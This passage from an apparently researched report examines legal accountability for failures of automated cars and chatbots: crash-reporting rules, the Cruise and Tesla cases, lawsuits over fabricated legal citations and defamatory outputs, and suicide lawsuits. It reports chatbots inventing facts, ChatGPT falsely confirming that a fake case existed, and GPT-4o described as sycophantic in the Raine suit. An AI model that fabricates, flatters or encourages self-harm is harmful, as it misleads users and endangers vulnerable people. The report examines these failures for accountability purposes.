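Matching incidents to filings introduces further gaps. Deliberate misuse accounts for 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the 1,901 matched to filings, mostly because nobody could name a listed company that had developed or deployed the system. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, so the finding that companies disclosed half of the relevant risks mostly describes a few very large companies. OpenAI has more incidents in the merged records than any company that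 filed with the SEC except Alphabet, but it is missing from the matched set because it did not file.

The finding that companies rarely explain incidents publicly is more reliable, because the bias towards publicised incidents probably makes companies look more open than they are. Companies face far more pressure to explain an incident that reaches the newspapers than one that nobody notices. If they seldom explain even the publicised failures, they are unlikely to say more in public about the obscure ones. They may disclose more in private. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so these databases would include such a report only if someone made it public.

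## Crash reporting and verdicts against carmakers, 2021 to 2026

Volunteer editors learn of an AI incident only if someone has published something about it. But since June 2021, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required carmakers in the United States to report certain crashes of automated and partly automated cars.

### What carmakers have to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, need a human driver's constant attention. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in certain conditions. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order names 106 manufacturers and operators. Private owners don't have to report.

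A company must report a crash if a system such as Autopilot was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver or the software had switched it off by then.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
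| Vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

The deadline runs from when the company receives any notice of the crash, including a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must file even if it has not verified the claim. A late, incomplete or false report can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

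NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. A company can also ask the agency to withhold three answers as confidential business information: the version of the software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider judging whether the driver or the company was at fault would badly need the last two.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, says the 2025 amendment "significantly eases" some of the reporting obligations. Companies previously had one day to report the worst crashes. They also had to file every month even if they had nothing to report, and to report Level 2 crashes in which a car needed towing but nobody was hurt. NHTSA also no longer requires reports of most minor collisions in which another vehicle hits an automated car, because it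 says such reports seldom help its investigators. It concedes that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still. If a robotaxi stops for no reason and the car behind dents its bumper, the company may no longer have to report the crash.

NHTSA estimates that it will receive 3,704 reports a year of crashes involving Level 2 systems and 5,425 of crashes involving automated driving systems. The agency says the Level 2 figure is consistent with what it has been receiving. Far fewer cars have automated driving systems, but their crashes lead to more reports, partly because their operators must report minor damage.

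Like the incident databases, the crash counts do not show whose product is safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to disclose how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they hear about. Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 systems each have 1,000 reportable crashes over the same distance. If one carmaker learned of 900 because its vehicles send it data automatically, and the other learned of 100 because it relies on customers' complaints, the second system would look nine times safer.

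### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The driver of the Nissan fled, and the woman survived with serious injuries.

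Cruise could reasonably blame the initial collision on a human driver, who caused it and then committed a crime by leaving the scene, but Cruise's own software caused the car to drag the pedestrian afterward.

The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from NHTSA, the city and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a review Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The review found that staff had meant to show officials the whole video and rely on it instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise gave journalists an account that ended with the car braking. Its first two written reports to NHTSA under the standing order also left out the dragging.

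The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV everything at the first meeting. On 26 October Cruise halted driverless rides across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

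In 2024, California's utilities commission, which issues permits for carrying passengers in driverless cars, fined Cruise $112,500. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and it paid another $500,000 in fines under an agreement with federal prosecutors. All three fines were for what Cruise had told officials, not for hitting or dragging the woman, who reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement. Quinn Emanuel had blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and had not found that staff set out to deceive them. But in its agreement with the prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

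The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The dragging itself contributed to it, because the DMV considered the cars unsafe. But the DMV had let Cruise keep operating based on its first understanding of the collision, and in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it had only asked the company to halve its fleet. If Cruise had given a full account on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended it, but Cruise could have offered a recall at once and truthfully pointed to the Nissan driver's role, a defence that its concealment made useless.

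General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money the business would need and growing competition. The concealment probably did not end the service by itself, though going more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars likely hurt it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Cruise, Tesla could blame a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign, went through the intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

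McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had also kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He settled with the victims separately, and their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami in July 2025.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three design defects: Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, it checked for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to watch the driver, and the automatic emergency brakes responded only to objects in the car's own lane. Tesla (2025) disputed these alleged defects in its motion to overturn the verdict. The NTSB had criticised Tesla for much the same things as the first two in 2017, after Joshua Brown's death at Williston. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had given drivers inadequate warnings.

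Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had never identified one with all the features they wanted. A system Cadillac had offered since 2017 weakens that argument. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. It is less certain that those two features would have saved Benavides. With Autopilot restricted in the same way, McGee would have had to drive on Card Sound Road without it. He might then have left the phone on the floor or reached for it anyway.

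The judge also let jurors hear Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot as evidence of what an ordinary buyer would expect from it. Tesla objected that McGee had never heard the statements and knew the car would not stop for a stop sign. The judge later ruled that the statements could not justify punitive damages because they had not caused the crash.

The parties fought hardest over data from the car. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or destroying it and showed the jury data recovered through a technical extraction, which Tesla challenged, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026). The judge had found that Tesla did not act in bad faith and that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered, but she still let the jury hear about Tesla's handling of the data. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press that jurors had understood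 the punitive damages as a response to Tesla's "cover up of a lot of the data". If so, Tesla, like Cruise, paid more for how it handled the evidence than for the crash. But Cummings was a witness for one side and not a juror, and the jury had also heard about other Autopilot crashes. Tesla quoted her remark because it supported the company's request for a new trial.

### From 33 percent to $243 million

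On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million.

| | Full amount | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | 33% = $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | 33% = $23.10 million |
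| Compensation in total | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

The percentages apply only to the compensation. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so Tesla owes all of them, and they make up 82 percent of what it owes. McGee's share of the compensation is $86.43 million, which the plaintiffs cannot collect from Tesla. They had already settled with McGee, so they get only the settlement amount from him.

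Blaming the driver therefore saved Tesla about two thirds of the compensation, and it would usually have saved more. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. If McGee had suffered $10 million in losses and sued, he would have received nothing under that rule, and $3.3 million in California, which reduces a claim by the claimant's share of the fault, however large. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness did not count against them.

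Tesla reportedly refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the appeal is listed as pending on *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla.

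| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as that share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
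| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row depends on which figure the court triples. According to Electrek, Tesla says Florida's cap applies to its own share, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked for the same limit if the court won't throw out the verdict. Tripling the full $129 million would allow up to $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

Tesla has a stronger argument against any punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a case over another fatal crash, a Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that Autopilot's design could not justify punitive damages, in part because the car complied with industry standards. Tesla considers the two cases materially identical. The plaintiffs can't easily use the dispute over data to distinguish them, because Bloom found no bad faith.

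In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the verdict would discourage companies from adding safety features. It warns that a car that braked for hazards outside its lane might also brake when there is no hazard and be hit from behind. This is a fair objection to the third alleged defect, but not to requiring a camera that watches the driver or software that stays off on unsuitable roads. Tesla, however, says it deserves a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury fails.

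### Settlements after the Miami verdict

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, writes that Tesla settles its fatal cases just before trial and lost badly the one time it did not. That overlooks Tesla's win in October 2023, when a jury in Riverside, California, cleared the company over a 2019 death. But Tesla has settled several prominent cases since the Miami verdict.

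Johna Story, 71, had stopped on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around an accident caused by sun glare when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a system that needs a human supervisor, hit and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver and settled on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The settlement did not end NHTSA's investigation, which began in 2024 and moved to a later stage in 2026. The agency had found other crashes in which the system failed to detect that glare, dust or fog was blinding its cameras, or warned the driver too late. These findings make it harder to attribute such crashes to driver inattention alone.

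In September 2026 Lambert reported another confidential settlement, with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez. He died in February 2023 when his Model S, travelling on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway. His family claimed that Tesla and Musk had misled him about what Autopilot could do. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed the system's limits but allowed the misrepresentation claims to continue, calling the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". Because of the settlement, no jury will decide those claims. McGee had never heard Musk's statements, so a trial in this case might have tested more directly whether a company that oversells a system shares the blame when a driver trusts it too much.

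New suits continue to name both the carmaker and the driver. In June 2026, a Texas family sued Tesla and the driver, who blames Autopilot, after a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

### Who gets the ticket when nobody is driving?

California could fine Cruise for an incomplete report, but its police could not ticket a robotaxi for a moving violation, such as running a red light, because those tickets go to the driver. Parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner, and the robotaxi company Waymo received 589 of them in San Francisco in 2024. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. Their citation books had no box for "robot", so they let the car go and contacted the company.

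California had already passed a law to deal with this, which took effect in July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. The law sets no fine for each notice, so an illegal U-turn may cost a company less than it would cost a human driver. But the DMV can use the notices as evidence when it decides whether to restrict or suspend a permit. Cruise's experience suggests that companies fear those penalties more than a fine.

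The law does not cover Level 2 systems, so if a Tesla on Autopilot runs a stop sign in California, the driver still gets the ticket.

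## False statements by chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, which engineers call hallucinations. Chatbot companies therefore warn users that answers may be wrong and should be checked, much as Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road. These warnings have helped one developer win in court, but a similar argument did not help an airline. Judges also punish lawyers for failing to check chatbot answers.

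### Lawyers and consultants who relied on the output

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for court decisions to counter this argument, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them and submitted it on 1 March 2023.

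According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. In April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them, and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One began as a suit over the death of George Varghese and turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May.

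Schwartz blamed ChatGPT. He testified that he had taken it for a "super search engine" and never thought it could make up a case. He also submitted screenshots in which he asked whether the Varghese case was real and ChatGPT replied that it was. But he had already looked for the case elsewhere and failed to find it. In June he gave a different account of the screenshots, which weakened them as an excuse. He said he had strongly suspected the case was fake when he asked, and that the answer had confirmed his doubts about ChatGPT.

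LoDuca in effect blamed Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He had trusted Schwartz and read the filing only for style. He had also obtained extra time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation.

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". Every lawyer who signs a federal court filing must first make a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. He found that both men had acted in bad faith and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to the judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions. Castel added that the record would look "quite different" if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's challenge. As with Cruise, concealment made the consequences of the original failure much worse.

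Schwartz had weeks to check the cases, knew of free websites where he could look them up, and had received a written challenge from the other side, so he was not a moral crumple zone.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually fake citations. The list grew from 129 cases in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to 2,184 by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026), an increase of more than 120 a month. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are in the United States. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so the list misses fakes that nobody noticed.

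These totals do not show the typical penalty or how often judges accepted an excuse. They also include many people who are not lawyers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the list for a Stanford law centre, writes that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases. She is not surprised that people who cannot afford a lawyer use free AI tools, but calls it a "scandal" that the tools have failed so many of them. The federal duty to check covers them too, but it requires only an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", so a judge can expect less of someone with no legal training. These litigants are closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than Schwartz was, because they may have no other source of legal help and little idea how to check the tool's answers.

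Clients can also penalise a professional for unchecked output. In July 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm published a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). Deloitte admitted using generative AI and issued a corrected version in September. CFO Dive reports that it refunded more than A$97,000, which was less than a quarter of the original contract value of about A$440,000. The department had bought the report from Deloitte, so it did not need to establish whether the software or a consultant had made each error.

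### Air Canada's chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in the reply ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada would not pay the refund.

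Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Comparing the chatbot to staff was a poor choice, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. The case is often remembered for the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which is how the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized the airline's position.

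Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. These findings established negligent misrepresentation.

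Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot had linked to the page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to compare the two. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. With so little at stake, Air Canada had little reason to prepare a full defence, so the case is a weak test of what a chatbot's deployer could argue.

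Business Law Today notes that the Moffatt ruling was not a court decision and that courts do not have to follow it. But they could reach the same result without it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of existing law on pre-programmed tools. Some lawmakers have gone further and barred the defence that an AI acted on its own. By contrast, Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. A customer could presumably sue such a firm, but it might not have enough money to pay.

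### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link he supplied. After further attempts, it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was untrue and never published it.

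Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the ruling as based on three independent reasons.

| Ground | What the judge found | Part played by the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Riehl did not believe it | Large, together with other signs of error |
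| Fault | Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice | Some, as evidence that OpenAI had told users about errors |
| Damages | Walters had no damages he could recover | None |

OpenAI warned users in a notice below ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing published by Law360. Its terms also made users responsible for checking anything they published. These warnings mattered because a statement is defamatory only if a reader would take it as a factual claim, and Riehl had reason not to take ChatGPT's output that way. They did not contractually waive Walters's right to sue.

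Riehl had other reasons to doubt the summary. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judge's finding that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". The lawsuit being summarized was too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained contradictions and other "red flags". A reader who had never seen ChatGPT make a mistake might reasonably have believed the same summary, even with the notice on the screen.

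Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. Actual malice, which public figures must prove in American defamation cases, means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The judge found that knowing a product makes mistakes was not enough, and that there was no evidence anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

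AEI, an American think tank, argues that the result encourages developers to be open about their products' flaws. But a notice is easy to add, and if it were always enough to defeat a claim, developers would have less reason to fix the flaws. The Georgia ruling does not establish that a notice is always enough, because Walters would have lost on fault and damages anyway.

### Claims against Google and Meta

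Later claimants have tried to supply the evidence Walters lacked, such as proof that readers believed the output, that the claimant lost business or that the company knew about the error.

| Claimant and defendant | Alleged false statement | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Robby Starbuck, an activist, against Meta | He took part in the January 2021 Capitol riot | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, against Google | The state attorney general had sued it | Request to return the case to state court, July 2025 |
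| Starbuck against Google | Sexual assault, a shooting and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss the suit, July 2026 |
| A German publisher and its subsidiary against Google | They ran subscription scams | Injunction, May 2026; Google announced plans to appeal in June |

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some said they had backed out because they read in Google search results that the company had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that it lost money, but it will still have to show that Google was at fault. The request to return the case to state court was still pending when Michael Lambert surveyed such suits in *Defamation in the AI Age*.

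Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, makes a similar claim over an AI Overview, one of the summaries Google places with its search results. He alleges that it linked him to criminal offences and cost him a concert. Search Engine Journal points out that Google's help pages say AI responses may include mistakes, but a concert organiser might never have opened those pages.

Meta hired Starbuck as an adviser on political bias in its AI when it settled with him, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The article also cites an October 2025 report that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

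Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's second suit. It argued that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, and that he had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). His lawyer called this "victim blaming". Microsoft had also blamed users for Tay, but Google's argument has more legal force because defamation requires that someone other than the victim receives the statement. If only Starbuck saw these outputs, he has no claim.

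In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams let the suit continue because Starbuck could possibly win, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. She had to accept some very weak allegations. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated responses saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built it to damage people like him. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its responses. This is a good objection because software that generates false criminal records can also generate false user statistics. Adams postponed that question until the two sides have exchanged evidence.

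She did the same with Google's warnings, because nobody had yet shown what they said or which readers had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Google cannot simply rely on that part of the Georgia ruling.

Starbuck's earlier complaints to Google give him a more promising argument. He first contacted the company publicly in December 2023, and its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs in the suit came on 14 August. The judge had not seen the letters. If they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them, Google would find it much harder to argue, as OpenAI did, that it had no way of knowing.

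Incident databases can be imprecise about which chatbot produced a false statement. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) attributes the statements to Bard, which Google had merged into Gemini about 18 months before the outputs at issue.

### A German court rejects "users can check"

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher complained in February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later.

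In a ruling on 28 May, a regional court in Munich treated the overview as Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies, so Google could not claim to be repeating someone else's allegation. The court also noted that the victim would otherwise have a gap in legal protection, because the websites had never made the false statement and could not be ordered to withdraw it.

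Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are generally liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

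The publisher asked for an injunction, which does not require proof of fault under German law, so this ruling does not show that Google would owe damages. The court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it disagreed with the ruling.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a more favourable view of AI search, finding that users understand the summaries as information drawn from other websites, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The decision does not directly contradict the Munich ruling because the case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, where the court had to decide whether the text was Google's own commercial communication. Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and suggests that the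 duty to check an answer after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement it is.

### Why the same warning has different effects

The rulings on Schwartz and OpenAI are consistent, since both courts expected the person using ChatGPT to check its output. Schwartz had a duty to the court to check, so a warning would only have made his failure harder to excuse. Riehl did check, and his doubts helped OpenAI because they meant he had not taken the accusation as fact.

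Moffatt had no duty to check the chatbot's answer. Air Canada set the fare rules and could check its chatbot's answers against them far more easily than each customer could. The decision does not mention any warning on the chatbot itself, and a prominent one might have made it less reasonable to rely on the answer. But even with a warning, an airline that offers a chatbot to answer fare questions would still have to explain why customers should not believe it.

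A general warning is weakest after someone has reported a specific falsehood. Readers of "This may contain mistakes" know that an error is possible, but the warning is no explanation for leaving a known error in place. It also does little for people like MacIsaac, who depend on readers to check the statement and may not learn of it until they have lost work. In lawsuits over suicides after chatbot use, by contrast, companies have invoked terms of use that the victims themselves accepted.

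## Lawsuits over suicides after chatbot use, 2023 to 2026

The first death widely blamed on a chatbot led to no reported lawsuit. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father of two had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He had already been deeply anxious about climate change, but his widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations.

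Chai Research, the company behind the app, had built Eliza on a free model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan told *Vice* that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had made the chatbot more emotional and engaging. Chai added a message offering help to users who discussed suicide, but *Vice* found that the app could still give dangerous answers.

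### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

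Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars suits over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led to a suicide, and that product liability law does not apply to services or ideas (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

A California appeals court accepted the speech argument in 1988, when it rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that Osbourne could not have foreseen the death. Unlike Osbourne, who recorded the same songs for everyone, a chatbot writes each reply for one user, who may have just said that he wants to die.

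In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

On product liability, Conway separated the app from what its characters said. Courts do not usually treat ideas as products. In 2002, a federal court refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product after a mother alleged that it had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a Lyft driver hit someone, because the alleged defect was in the app itself. Garcia alleged that design defects in Character.AI had made the harmful conversations possible, so Conway ruled that she could sue over those defects, but not over the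 ideas the characters expressed.

The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* makes both points sound more settled than they were. At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway had not found that the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

Character Technologies had displayed a reminder above its chats that everything the characters said was made up, though a parent who never opened the app would not see it. The reminder might help against a claim like Mark Walters's, where the harm came from a false statement. But Garcia complained of the danger that a child would become attached to a character he knew was invented. She alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway found this sufficient for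 a failure-to-warn claim.

### The claim against Google

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google before founding Character Technologies, and Google hired them back in August 2024. Google said the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed the app. This is the familiar deflection of blaming a supplier or customer, with Google here as the supplier.

Conway let Garcia pursue Google in two ways, the first as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have run without Google's chips. The chips alone would be a weak basis for liability, because a company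 that sells general-purpose equipment is not normally responsible for what its customers make with it.

Garcia's second claim was that Google had aided and abetted the wrong. She had to allege that Character Technologies had committed a violation, and that Google knew about the violation and gave substantial help. She cited internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier Google model that she said Character.AI was based on. Conway wrote that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

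The judge refused to let the defendants appeal early. Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, with terms that are largely undisclosed. At about the same time, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Google had failed to get the claims against it dismissed by arguing that it was separate from Character Technologies, but no jury decided whether that argument was right. The public record does not show how much either company paid or whether the settlements required changes to the app.

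### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims including defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist". It also alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations or send them to a human, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers also said they would prove OpenAI had rushed its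 chatbot to market for profit.

The suit concerns GPT-4o, the model Adam used. His parents say OpenAI designed it to be humanlike and sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 because it was too flattering, which shows that the company could reverse this trait when it noticed it. But OpenAI had released that update two weeks after Adam's death, so that version could not have harmed him.

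OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. The table matches the answer's main arguments to the deflections in earlier cases, and includes the argument from OpenAI's later filings that ChatGPT is a service.

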